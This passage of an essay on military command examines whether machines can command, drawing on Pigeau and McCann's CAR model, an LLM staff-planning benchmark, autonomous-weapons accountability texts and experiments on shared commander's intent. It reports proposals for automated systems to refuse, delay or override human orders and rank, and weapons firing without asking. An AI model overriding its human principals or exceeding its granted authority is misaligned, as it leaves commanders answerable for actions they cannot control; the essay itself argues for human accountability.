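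Finally, the machine must apply what it knows without a prompt. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this. It gave twenty language models the documents that a military staff would receive at the start of planning for ten invented crises, with ten to twelve documents for each. The models had to write the brief in which a staff works out what its mission requires. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements drawn up by experts.

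In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while separate planning for regime change awaits a political decision. A good brief should address this tension and keep the two apart, because mixing them would support the accusation that the rescue is a pretext for invasion. A human staff officer might well see this without instructions.

The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the models, briefs included 58 per cent of the points a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that needed facts from several documents, and 33 per cent of those the writer had to infer. Six in ten failures were omissions. The models did best on the limits on the operation, at 72 per cent, and on the higher commander's mission and intent, at 66 per cent. They did much worse on the information the commander would need for later decisions, at 31 per cent.

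These figures are evidence against relying on a machine to fill in whatever an order omits. They don't show how a human staff would have done, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison. The experts who checked the grading also agreed with one another only moderately. The models had to keep to 3,000 words, so they may sometimes have left out a point to save space. The test is easier than the general case in one respect, since a reader could work out even the inferred points from the documents and standard doctrine, whereas no document records what a particular major thinks about casualties.

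Robot designers face a similar gap on a smaller scale. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people who describe missions often leave out individual tasks and their required order, and that a language model working directly from the description may overlook them too. The researchers had the model rewrite the description using an expert's template and list which tasks depend on which before planning.

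*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a paper on spacecraft approaching one another in orbit, uses a language model to turn an operator's command into a deliberately partial record of the mission. Later planning stages preserve whatever the record contains, including wrong guesses, so the researchers preferred to leave uncertain entries blank. They tested the language model by composing each mission first and generating the command from it with templates. This gave them an exact answer to check against, but it prevented the test from measuring how well the model recovers intent that the operator never expressed.

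Leaving blanks makes sense when a later stage can fill them safely. The spacecraft planner has a graph of permitted manoeuvres, and software rejects any combination that does not fit it. Soldiers have no complete list of permitted moves. A machine in the lieutenant's place at the roadblock would have to decide what it could offer the militia. An order that left this blank would be adequate only if the machine already knew what the lieutenant's commander would never allow.

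## The view that only humans can command

Even if the machine at the roadblock knew everything the lieutenant's order left out, including what her commander would never allow, Pigeau and McCann would still deny that it could command the convoy. They based their 2002 account on what they called a fundamental assumption, "only humans command", which excludes a machine no matter how much it knows.

### Three grounds for the assumption

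Pigeau and McCann wrote that only humans think inventively and flexibly enough to solve complicated, unexpected operational problems. They also wrote that only humans accept responsibility on the scale that military success or failure demands, and that only humans have the drive to raise performance from satisfactory to outstanding. They considered the assumption self-evident, so they did not compare people with machines to test it.

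They thought creativity, though not genius, was the most important requirement for command. Their examples include negotiating a way through checkpoints and finding another route when driving home from work. They argued that machines only carry human creativity forward, because algorithms do not set their own initial conditions.

The assumption applies to soldiers of every rank, but it does not mean that people should always command, since following a procedure is often best. People can therefore both command and control, while machines can only control.

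### Competency, authority and responsibility

If every soldier can command, something else must distinguish a general from a recruit. Pigeau and McCann proposed three dimensions, competency, authority and responsibility, whose initials give the CAR model its name.

Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. Armies test and train the physical and intellectual skills thoroughly but put much less effort into the others, although a commander needs emotional toughness to live with the harm her decisions may cause.

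Authority is the power to act, and it has two sources. A government grants legal authority through laws and regulations. Legal authority includes powers that no company has, such as compelling obedience and knowingly sending people into danger. Peers and subordinates informally grant personal authority to someone whose ability, character and example they respect. A guerrilla leader may have almost no legal authority. An officer with only legal authority can still give orders, but her command will be limited and rigid.

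Responsibility is the degree to which a person accepts the legal and moral liability that goes with command. Its extrinsic part is a willingness to answer to superiors for the resources they assigned, and to followers for the trust they gave. A superior can list in writing everything a subordinate must answer for, but extrinsic responsibility exists only once the subordinate accepts the list. Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation a person feels towards the mission without anyone imposing it. Pigeau and McCann associated it with honour, loyalty and duty, and considered it the most fundamental component of all because it drives creativity. It resembles the commitment they later made a condition of common intent.

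For any given level of competency, authority and responsibility can combine in four ways:

| | High responsibility | Low responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High authority** | Maximal command, in balance | Dangerous command |
| **Low authority** | Ineffectual command | Minimal command, in balance |

Their example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the UN force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. He felt extreme responsibility for the mission but had little power to carry it out. Command is dangerous when someone has power and will not answer for its use, and states try to prevent this by threatening punishment.

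Pigeau and McCann wanted authority and responsibility to rise together as a soldier's competency grows. They called the region where the three match the balanced command envelope. Outside it, a soldier may have more power than he can handle, like a recruit with a colonel's powers, or too little to keep him interested. Small departures can help, as when an acting appointment spurs someone to learn the job. They left the exact shape of the region to future research.

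### Giving authority to a machine

In their one paragraph on automation, Pigeau and McCann wrote that "empowering" automated systems to defend or attack on their own looks attractive as weapons become faster. A warship's captain, for example, might set the air-defence system to fire at incoming missiles without asking him. The system then has the authority to fire but cannot accept responsibility for what it hits, so it falls into the dangerous quadrant. The navy will still hold the captain responsible for the result, although he has given up part of his authority over it, so he may fall into the ineffectual quadrant.

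This argument also applies to better machines. The navy would be tempted to give a more competent system more authority, but the system would still have no responsibility, so the imbalance would grow as the technology improved. A promising lieutenant, by contrast, can accept more responsibility with each promotion.

However, the passage fits badly with the assumption it is meant to support. The quadrants describe kinds of command, so if only humans command, the air-defence system does not belong in any of them. If it does belong in the dangerous quadrant, then it is commanding. The other occupants of that quadrant are people, and a tyrant who refuses to answer for his orders has still given orders. In a note on abuses of command, Pigeau and McCann name Hitler, Eichmann and the massacre at My Lai.

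A court can still try a person who refused responsibility, but it cannot try a program. In this respect, a machine with authority is more worrying than a reckless officer. This is a reason why machines should not command, but it does not show that they cannot.

### Creativity and drive since 2002

Whether machines can solve unexpected problems is a factual question, and the answer has changed. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Pigeau and McCann cite a psychologist's definition of creativity as a process marked by originality, adaptiveness (it must address a problem) and realization (someone must work the idea out in full). A new proof of an open problem meets all three conditions. Phones can also find drivers another way home.

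They also mention later definitions that add intention and personal identity. Someone could use these to deny that a program creates anything, but the claim would then no longer be about what machines can do, and nothing a machine achieved could refute it.

War is in some ways a harder test than mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, whereas a commander works from partial reports against an enemy who is trying to mislead her. In the planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, language models missed most of what a staff had to infer, which suggests that their military judgement lags behind their mathematics. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but they regard its effect on how people think and decide as unexplored. The 2002 claim therefore holds only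 in a weaker form, that people still handle some unexpected military problems better than machines do, and further progress could remove that advantage too.

Pigeau and McCann supported their claim about drive with the work-to-rule protest, but a program does not resent its employer or get tired, and current systems will keep trying different approaches to a task for hours. If drive means persistence, machines have it. Pigeau and McCann, though, traced motivation to a sense of duty that makes a soldier care whether the mission succeeds. No one can tell from a machine's performance whether it has this sense of duty, and it is not obvious that an army needs it to if it already performs well.

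### A machine that alters an order

Imagine a language model in a company headquarters. The battalion orders the company to cross a river at a ford at dawn so that it can block the road on the far side, but reports show that the ford has flooded. The model works out that the aim is to block the road, finds a bridge upstream, changes the timings and sends each platoon a new task.

Unlike the platoon commander who passes an order on unchanged, the model has interpreted its order and altered it to suit the situation, which Pigeau and McCann count as commanding. It has also created new plans and made unanticipated changes to old ones, which they list as acts of commanding.

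They could reply that its changes come from training that people designed, so any creativity belongs to the designers. But their own theory traces a captain's reading of an order to his training and upbringing, and nobody concludes that his instructors commanded the company. Annett and Giordano (2025) warn in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that autonomy in particular functions does not make a system autonomous as a whole. A better reply would be that, by the same reasoning, a model that performs one act of command has not become a commander. This is fair, but Pigeau and McCann separated the act from the position. They insisted that people who are not commanders can command, and their definition covers the act.

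Only the word "human" in "the creative expression of human will" excludes the model, then. Pigeau and McCann put it there to express their assumption that only humans command, so the definition makes that assumption true by stipulation and cannot also be evidence for it. They had complained that NATO's definitions were circular, and a milder version of that complaint applies to their own. Their definition also leaves out accountability, the best reason for treating humans differently, which appears only later as a dimension of the CAR model.

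### Machines that command and obey

In *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005), the Australian defence scientists Dale Lambert and Jason Scholz used the same model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They proposed "ubiquitous command and control", in which every platform, from frigates to missiles, would have some ability to command. Most of this ability would come from software, because software is easy to copy. If an enemy destroyed the headquarters, the force would weaken gradually, since the remaining platforms could reorganise command among themselves.

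Lambert and Scholz described command as the creative expression of intent to another. The Canadian definition is similar, but it specifies a human will and does not require a second party. In Lambert and Scholz's system, each decision-maker, human or automated, could ask, tell, command and obey. It would choose between competing requests according to what best served the whole system in the time available, even if that meant overriding military rank. Intent could start with anyone and spread if others agreed to it, an arrangement they called "mission agreement" to distinguish it from mission command.

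Lambert and Scholz wanted to use experiments, rather than prior belief, to decide how to divide work between people and machines. People can act heroically, as when the crew and controllers of Apollo 13 improvised a way home, or dangerously, as when the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner, and often the same people do both. Lambert and Scholz wanted machines to leave people alone where people were likely to excel, and to assist or even override them where they were likely to fail.

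Their best-known example is the "moral weapon". Someone orders a missile to destroy a railway bridge, and as it approaches, it detects a passenger train on the bridge. If its designers had built in the rules of engagement, it could delay the strike until the train had passed. A person could override such a weapon's refusal, and the system would log the decision for later review.

This example is persuasive partly because the machine has so little authority. A missile that can only refuse or delay a strike is much less dangerous than one that can choose its targets. Its mistakes usually mean only a missed strike, though that can be serious if, for instance, soldiers under attack were relying on it. But the case for letting machines decline orders does not justify letting them issue orders, and Lambert and Scholz wanted both.

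They cited Pigeau and McCann directly on responsibility. They wrote that when software takes over a function that a person performed, it "must accept the authority, responsibility and competency" that go with it. Competency comes first in this scheme, whereas an army normally starts with rank. The agent makes agreements according to what it can do, it becomes responsible for what it has agreed to, and its authority depends on its role in those agreements.

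To make such agreements work, Lambert and Scholz designed a protocol based on contract law. One agent requests a task, others propose ways to do it, and an accepted offer binds both parties. Whoever breaks the agreement is liable for damages. This would let a commander trace which agent had promised what, but it supplies only a thin version of responsibility. Damages deter people and companies because they have something to lose. A program that owns nothing, has no career and cannot go to prison can record that it has accepted an obligation, but the record gives the victims of a mistake nobody to hold to account.

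The disagreement is thus about what "accept" means. Lambert and Scholz treat acceptance as a step in a procedure, which software can perform, while Pigeau and McCann treat it as a willingness to bear liability, which requires someone who can bear it. Even if experiments showed that a machine picks out targets better than any officer, they would not show who should answer when it picks the wrong one.

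### Who answers for a machine's decision

Governments have so far sided with the Canadians on this point. In December 2025 a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons provisionally agreed on a draft. That draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says that states and individuals remain responsible at all times because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". It would require states to operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. REAIM (2026), the latest in a series of international summits on military AI, produced a similar statement that covers more than weapons. It says that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility for decisions, and that decision-support systems should not replace human judgement.

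Neither document creates a new treaty obligation. The experts' draft was to inform a November 2026 conference of the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the talks ended without agreement on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The existing laws of war still apply, and in the experts' words they impose obligations on states and people, "not on machines".

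These statements concern liability rather than whether a machine can create a good plan, so progress in AI does not weaken them. States could in principle change the rule, since the law already holds companies liable although companies have no conscience. But a fine on a company hurts its owners and managers, and a program has no such group behind it except the people who built, bought or used it. Holding the program liable would either penalize those people indirectly or let them escape liability.

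Australia, Lambert and Scholz's own country, has taken the same position. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) call for AI to work "in concert with human judgement". They also make officials personally accountable for the actions and decisions of AI-enabled functions, according to a passage quoted in The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*. The article objects to the policy's requirement that officials be able to trace how inputs lead to outputs, which it considers unachievable for electronic-warfare systems that keep learning in the field.

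This objection describes the ineffectual quadrant in modern terms. A writer on The Cove, an Australian Army website, also describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations and must answer for them, though he did not build or review them and cannot fully audit them. Another writer, at the Modern War Institute at West Point, sees a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises before anyone can intervene.

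Such pressure already exists. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), American forces used AI tools to manage data in a campaign that struck 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because staffs can work on many at once and prepare some long beforehand.

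A captain whose air-defence system fires by itself has lost the chance to stop a particular shot, but he can keep much of his authority by using it earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explores "advance control directives", by which a person authorises a system's future actions beforehand, as in a contract. The UN experts' draft includes measures that would make such a directive more than a formality. They would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and ensure that people can switch it off in time. A captain who understands the system and sets narrow limits has made a real decision, for which he can reasonably answer, but he decides less as the limits widen.

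The commander with ninety seconds has full legal authority because he can reject the recommendation, but he lacks the time and knowledge to judge it. On the Canadian model, he therefore does not have enough competency for this decision. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets even where a human formally remains in control. Requiring the commander's signature does not prevent this, but better training, fewer recommendations or more time might.

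Pigeau and McCann presented the loss of balance as a likely result of empowering a machine. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence studies centre, instead attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Both can be right. A ship's captain facing an incoming missile has only seconds to decide, and no institution chose that limit. But an army striking a fixed building usually sets the pace itself. If it gives the commander ninety seconds to approve the strike, it has chosen to hold him responsible for something he had no real chance to judge.

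## How well subordinates share the commander's intent

Mission command works only if subordinates know what their commander wants. In the 1990s and 2000s, a few researchers tested this with officers writing orders in garrison and multinational staffs planning imaginary campaigns. They found a good deal of misunderstanding, but they disagreed about what counts as sharing an intent and had no common way to measure it.

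### Company commanders and their superiors

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant-colonel who taught at West Point, ran an experiment with four active-duty battalions. He gave each battalion commander a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with an intent statement. His four company commanders had another week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. They believed the exercise was practice in writing orders.

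Shattuck then invented two reports of a changed situation for each battalion. In one, something had blocked the company's task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and its commander had to decide what to do next. Shattuck thought the intent statements gave enough guidance for a decision in both cases. The battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do, they described what they would do, and he compared the answers.

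Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, giving 32 responses. Stewart reports in his 2009 article that the battalion commanders judged 17 of these to match their intent. Shattuck had recorded the officers' reasoning, and after studying it he discounted six of the 17. In three cases, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the responses.

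Stewart objected that Shattuck had tested whether subordinates chose what their superior would have chosen, a stricter test than whether they stayed within his intent. Suppose a battalion commander wants a company to block a road beyond a flooded ford. He expects the company to cross by a bridge upstream, but the company commander stays on the near bank and puts the road under artillery fire, which also keeps the enemy from using it. An army that expects one solution would call this a mismatch, but an army that uses intent to set a boundary might be pleased.

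On Stewart's view, the three responses "along the right lines" may well have been successes. So may some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected, because nobody asked them whether those actions would have been acceptable even though they were unexpected. The same 32 responses therefore give different scores depending on the question:

| Question | Responses that pass |
|---|---|
| Did the action match, and did the company commander reach it by sound reasoning? | 11 (34%) |
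| Did it match or come close enough for the battalion commander, again by sound reasoning? | 14 (44%) |
| Did the battalion commander accept it as a match, whatever the reasoning? | 17 (53%) |
| Would it have satisfied his intent? | Unknown, but probably at least 17 |

Stewart's criticism does not justify accepting all 15 rejected responses, though. One company commander proposed to reposition his unit when he had no time to do so, and the enemy would have struck its flank as it moved. A few would not act without more information. Others ignored reports of enemy units, or kept to their assigned task when a nearby event threatened the aims of the whole force. Few commanders would set boundaries wide enough to allow these choices.

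Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms, even though they had all trained in the same army. A commander who orders a "delay" has stated his intent, but officers learn what the word means in training. Explicit intent can evidently be misunderstood even when everyone reads the same text.

The company commanders whose responses matched had referred to the battalion commander's intent statement, and those whose responses did not match generally had not. This is weak evidence against Rolls's proposal to drop the paragraph, though careful officers may be more likely both to consult the order and to decide well.

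Pigeau and McCann's theory implies that an officer who has served longer under a commander should infer his intent better. Shattuck's company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and he found no sign that longer service helped, but with only 16 officers he could easily have missed a real effect. The small sample also makes his main result, 17 matches in 32 responses, imprecise. Even if the responses had been independent, they would be compatible with a true match rate anywhere between about 37 and 69 per cent. They were not independent, because each officer gave two and each battalion commander judged eight, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

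Shattuck wanted commanders to train subordinates until they responded as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes. In his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's volume, Stewart accepted that this would help co-ordination but feared that it could suppress creativity, much as Pigeau and McCann worried about a unit of clones. Stewart also describes a test proposed by Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo, who had not yet tried it. A senior commander would read his subordinates' orders and judge whether they use the available forces to best serve his intent. This leaves subordinates free to find their own solution, although a commander judging what is "best" may still compare it with his own.

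### Telling true statements from false ones

Andrew Leggatt tested a much larger group in Multinational Experiment 3, the American-led planning experiment of 2004 in which the coalition staff failed to produce its final order. On each of four days, participants marked six statements about what the commander wanted as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. The commander, a US Marine Corps major-general, had helped to word the statements and chose each day's six from a larger pool. None of the statements repeated his published guidance word for word.

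A percentage of correct answers can be misleading, because someone who marks every statement true gets all the true ones right. Leggatt therefore used signal detection theory, which measures a reader's ability to tell true statements from false ones separately from any tendency to favour one answer. Psychologists first developed the theory to describe how people pick out a stimulus from irrelevant ones.

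The calculation uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that the reader marks true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that the reader wrongly marks true. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations. A reader who accepts 80 per cent of the true statements and 20 per cent of the false ones has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. One who accepts 80 per cent of both has a sensitivity of zero, because the answers do not depend on whether the statement is true.

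Leggatt compared staff in different countries. According to Stewart, location made no difference except in nations where English was not the main language, where staff did significantly worse but were just as confident as the others. They may have misunderstood the commander, the test statements or both. They may also have understood the words but missed some of the unstated meaning. Only this last explanation involves implicit intent, and the scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

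Leggatt also compared functional teams, such as plans, logistics and knowledge management, and found that those closest to the commander in the organisation did better than the others. All the teams were equally good at recognising true statements, so the advantage came entirely from rejecting false ones. Leggatt's analysis suggested that the better teams were more cautious and tended to answer "false" when unsure. They must also have been better at telling true statements from false ones, because greater caution alone would have made them reject more true statements too.

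Stewart suspected that their advantage came from implicit intent, which he thought subordinates need most when working out what a commander does not want. Teams that dealt more with the commander and his immediate staff might have learned to do this. If so, the result is the best evidence from these experiments that people absorb unstated intent by working near a commander. But the same teams may also have heard more of his explicit guidance or had abler members. Stewart also wanted to know whether the false statements described outcomes the commander wanted to avoid or things he considered unimportant.

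### Two accounts of the same experiment

Farrell, who analysed the experiment for Canada, reported that participants answered 70 per cent of the statements correctly on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For a participant with no bias towards either answer, that corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.05. Scores did not differ significantly between the four days, and the average confidence rating was 5 out of 7. Farrell placed the result between low and medium common intent.

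His baseline of 50 per cent is questionable. The commander always chose some true and some false statements, but not necessarily the same number of each. If four of the six were true, a participant who marked everything true would score 67 per cent without understanding anything.

Farrell and Leggatt also disagreed about basic facts. Farrell wrote that only the coalition headquarters, about 64 people, had answered the statements, while Leggatt counted 105 people who had completed all four sets. Farrell thought the statements tested only explicit intent, while Leggatt described a mixture of explicit and implicit intent. Stewart thought the British and Canadian analysts had probably used different data. That could explain the different numbers of people, but hardly the disagreement about what the statements tested. Farrell's paper is inconsistent on this point, since elsewhere in it the method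 is said to measure implicit intent "to some degree".

The disagreement is understandable, because researchers cannot tell from a statement's wording alone which kind of intent it tests. They would also have to know what each participant had already heard. For example, "The major would rather take the hill late than lose many lives" tests explicit intent if a captain has heard her say so, but implicit intent if the captain has inferred it from her past decisions.

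Farrell tried three other measures. Watching participants during the commander's briefings was useless because they sat silently in front of their screens. The other two measures were how often the organisers had to change the procedure and how often the players did. These changes were frequent, but he could not tell whether they were a cause or a result of low common intent.

For his remaining measure, he asked each team how consistent the other teams' actions were with its own actions and with the commander's intent. The coalition headquarters scored between 66 and 70 per cent for consistency with the commander's intent on the five days he measured it. He counted scores above 80 per cent as high and below 70 as low, but admitted that these thresholds were arbitrary. He concluded that three of his four measures indicated low to medium common intent. Their agreement means little because he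 chose the thresholds and could not interpret the interventions.

On the first day of ratings, the command group judged the planners' actions 83 per cent consistent with its own, while the planners gave the command group 71 per cent. The command group generally considered the whole staff highly consistent, but the operations team often rated its colleagues at 50 per cent or lower. The people around the commander thus had an unusually favourable view of how well everyone was working together, and a commander who relied on it could easily overestimate how far his intent had spread.

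### Better connections and worse scores

*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that the US Army Research Laboratory ran with Singapore's armed forces in October 2006. The participants, most of them Singaporean, staffed a coalition headquarters and two brigades in an imaginary peace-enforcement operation. In one run they had e-mail, text chat, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings when possible. In the other they also had internet telephony, video conferencing, shared maps and whiteboards, and shared document-editing software. The researchers expected the better-connected group to understand the commander better.

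Participants marked eight statements true or false at the start, middle and end of each run. One true statement was that sharing information with non-governmental organisations fitted the commander's intent to avoid civilian casualties. A false one was that receiving media credit for the recapture of a naval facility fitted his intent. Mean sensitivity, a measure of how well participants told true statements from false ones, was 1.35 in the poorly connected group and only 0.49 in the well-connected group. For participants with no bias towards answering true or false, these scores correspond to about 75 and 60 per cent correct. The difference was statistically significant, although the researchers could analyse only 21 people from the first run and 23 from the second.

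The runs also differed in ways unrelated to software. They had different commanders and, apart from six Americans who served in both, different staffs. About two-thirds of the participants in the poorly connected run had served in peace operations, compared with 18 per cent of those who answered the question in the other run. The researchers also wrote new statements during each run, partly from what they saw the commander write and do, so one group may have faced a harder test. They treated commander's intent and situation awareness as interchangeable, so some statements may have tested knowledge of events instead of intent.

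The commanders also behaved differently. The one with fewer tools made a staff officer responsible for seeing that everyone, including the brigades, understood his intent, which the officer did in meetings and by e-mail. The other commander pressed his staff to use everything the software offered, and observers thought the staff may have been overwhelmed. Some officers were following as many as eight chats on one screen.

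The experiment therefore shows only that better communications don't guarantee understanding, not that they reduce it. That finding agrees with Pigeau and McCann's criticism of the belief that a network will make soldiers organise themselves. An officer whose job is to explain the commander's intent may help more than a video link, but nobody can separate his contribution from his colleagues' greater experience.

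The two groups were equally confident in their answers, although one was much less accurate. The same thing had happened among the non-English-speaking nations in Multinational Experiment 3. This matters because a subordinate who is confident but wrong will carry on without asking for clarification. One exception was the most accurate functional team in Leggatt's analysis, which was also the most confident.

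Some researchers have tried to expose such errors during training. Shattuck suggested filming a commander and his subordinates as they separately reasoned aloud about the same unexpected event, then having them watch the recordings together. In Britain, Jules Molloy and colleagues built a prototype computer program in which trainees write orders, receive news of a change and say how sure they are that their teammates read the intent as they did. The program does not score the answers, so a trainer has to find the misunderstandings. Stewart thought training was probably the most promising way to improve how well intent is shared, ahead of technology.

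Farrell and his colleagues studied this again in Multinational Experiment 4, which compared a single-site headquarters with one spread over several sites. Observers of staff meetings rated how well each staff understood the commander's orders and guidance. These ratings generally rose over the experiment, and the single-site headquarters scored higher at five of the six measurements. Participants' ratings of one another's consistency also rose over three weeks and were again higher in the single-site headquarters.

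Farrell took the observers' ratings as a measure of explicit intent and the consistency ratings as a measure of implicit intent. Stewart doubted that the two kinds of intent could be separated this way. Observers need to understand the commander's intent before they can judge whether others do. What people do in a meeting reflects unstated expectations as well as orders, and consistent action depends partly on what the commander has said.

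Multinational Experiment 3 had not shown a benefit from working in one place. The NATO staff, who shared a single building, rated their consistency with the commander's intent at 65 to 66 per cent, slightly below the dispersed coalition staff. The two experiments differed in design and purpose, so neither result disproves the other, but together they are a weak basis for deciding where to put a headquarters.

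### Ranking possible actions

Another way to test understanding is to have commanders and subordinates rank the same list of actions. Peter Murphy tried this with brigade commanders and their battle group commanders during the Australian Army's Headline 2000 experiment. He described a series of situations in one sentence each and offered four possible reactions. Each officer, working alone, ranked the reactions in light of the brigade commander's intent.

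Murphy had too few participants for a formal analysis. In some cases the commander and his team agreed closely. In another, three subordinates agreed closely with one another but not with their superior. They would probably have co-ordinated their actions well while doing something he did not want. Their agreement would not count as common intent, but an observer who measured only how well they worked together would have missed the problem.

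Stewart noticed an ambiguity in Murphy's description, which says that officers ranked the reactions by how likely they were to occur. Stewart assumed that Murphy meant how well the reactions suited the commander's intent. An officer who took the instruction literally might have ranked a reaction highly because he expected his colleagues to choose it, even if he thought it wrong.

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) used rankings in a simulated law-enforcement task and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the options in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If a commander ranks four options A, B, C, D and a subordinate ranks them B, A, C, D, the usual formula gives 0.8. This is more forgiving than Shattuck's method, in which a subordinate whose favourite was the commander's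 close second choice could count as a mismatch.

Winner and colleagues compared two kinds of intent statement in missions that changed unexpectedly. One gave the values subordinates should use to prioritise actions, and the other prescribed a preference for particular actions. The statement of values produced more agreement between commander and subordinates.

The result supports the view that commanders should explain their purpose. It also suggests that a commander can state at least some of the values that Pigeau and McCann count as part of implicit intent. Subordinates who were not given the values were evidently less able to supply them on their own. However, the task simulated police work, and the values that matter in a long campaign may be harder to write down.

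The tone of an intent statement may matter as well as its content. In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, Hayne, Troup and Li gave teams in a gaming environment one of two intent statements and found that an authoritative tone significantly improved measures of teamwork. Better teamwork does not necessarily mean better understanding of the intent, as Murphy's three officers illustrate.

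### Whether common intent is a valid construct

In Stouffer and Farley's volume, Bryant, Blais and Baranski argued that nobody had yet validated common intent as a psychological construct. A construct is a quality, such as anxiety, that psychologists infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. They validate it by showing that measurements of it behave as the theory predicts. Bryant and colleagues found the idea of common intent rich and thought it could be validated, but saw no established method for studying it.

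Farrell's consistency ratings show how easily the circular reasoning they feared can enter an experiment. In the theory, common intent produces co-ordinated action, but Farrell inferred common intent from participants' impressions that their actions fitted together. With this design, a researcher could never find a staff that shared an intent but failed to co-ordinate, or one that co-ordinated without sharing an intent, so the experiment cannot test whether common intent causes co-ordination.

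According to Bryant, Blais and Baranski, researchers who want to validate a test of common intent must first define the concept clearly enough to agree on whether a given question belongs to it, which Farrell and Leggatt could not do for their 24 statements. They must also decide whether common intent is one quality or several, such as shared knowledge, attitudes, beliefs and values. The items in the test should then give consistent results, although a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

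The theory must then make predictions that could fail. Groups expected to differ in common intent should score differently, and scores should change with time or when an experimenter changes something relevant. People's scores should correlate strongly with measures of related qualities and weakly with measures of unrelated ones. A failed prediction may mean that the experiment was flawed, the theory is wrong, or the test does not measure common intent, so no single experiment or statistic can show whether the theory and the test are sound.

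The experiments of the 2000s meet a few of these requirements. The theory predicts that staff who work closely with a commander will understand him better, and Leggatt's teams did. It also predicts improvement over time, which Farrell saw in Multinational Experiment 4 but not in Multinational Experiment 3. Shattuck found no benefit from longer service, which counts against the theory unless his sample was too small. Thomas and colleagues treated intent and situation awareness as the same thing, so they could not show that common intent is a separate quality.

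Mission success is a poor measure of shared intent, because a force may win through its enemy's blunder or lose through faulty intelligence, however well its officers understood their commander. Experts could judge shared intent instead, but Bryant, Blais and Baranski expected their judgments to differ widely because military plans are complex and specific to each mission. They thought researchers might be able to adapt methods from the study of shared mental models. For example, participants could sort cards bearing concepts from an operation into groups, and researchers could compare the results to see whether participants organise the problem alike.

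Stewart wrote in the same volume that no validated measure existed for checking the others, so any claim about how much common intent is enough was arbitrary. However, Winner and colleagues had reported a year earlier that their experiment validated a ranking measure. Their measure covers one observable part of common intent, agreement about which actions are preferable. It does not establish that implicit and explicit intent are distinct, or that either is divided into layers.

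### The unstated share

These experiments support the claim that trained officers often misread their commander's stated intent, but they do not show how much of the misreading came from what he left unsaid. An officer may choose wrongly because he does not share the commander's assumptions, or because he has misunderstood a term, overlooked a report or reasoned badly. Shattuck's recordings helped separate these causes only because he examined each decision individually.

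Shattuck could have gone further with his material. Stewart pointed out that comparing each battalion order with the responses its author expected would show how much the company commanders had to supply for themselves. A captain who stayed at a crossing needed little implicit intent if the order ranked holding it above destroying the enemy, but a great deal if the order gave no priorities. Stewart's reviews of the work include no such comparison for Shattuck's officers.

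Stewart also proposed systematically varying how much true and false statements depend on implicit intent. Leggatt had mixed the two kinds but did not report a formal analysis of the mixture. An experimenter could go further and give the same order to officers who had trained with the commander and to equally able officers who had never met him. If the commander's own officers did better on questions the order did not answer, the difference would be a fair estimate of what they had learned from serving with him. It would still miss what both groups had absorbed from their shared army and country, which Pigeau and McCann consider the larger part. To detect that, the experimenter would also need officers from another army and a way to keep language differences from spoiling the comparison.

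## Which parts of unstated intent a machine could hold

Pigeau and McCann gave two explanations for why commanders leave part of their intent unstated. In 2000 they emphasised beliefs and values that people are largely unaware of holding. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, who summarised that account in Stouffer and Farley's volume, wrote that people acquire implicit intent "without explicit or conscious effort". But in their 2006 chapter of *The Operational Art*, Pigeau and McCann wrote that commanders leave it unsaid because doing so is expedient.

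If a colonel leaves something out because she is short of time, a staff officer can ask her about it later and type the answer into a database, but she can't answer if she has never noticed that she believes it. Pigeau and McCann seem to have thought that both happen, since their 2006 chapter still refers to tacit knowledge that people share through socialization. They did not estimate how much unstated intent is of each kind.

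### What people cannot say and what they have not said

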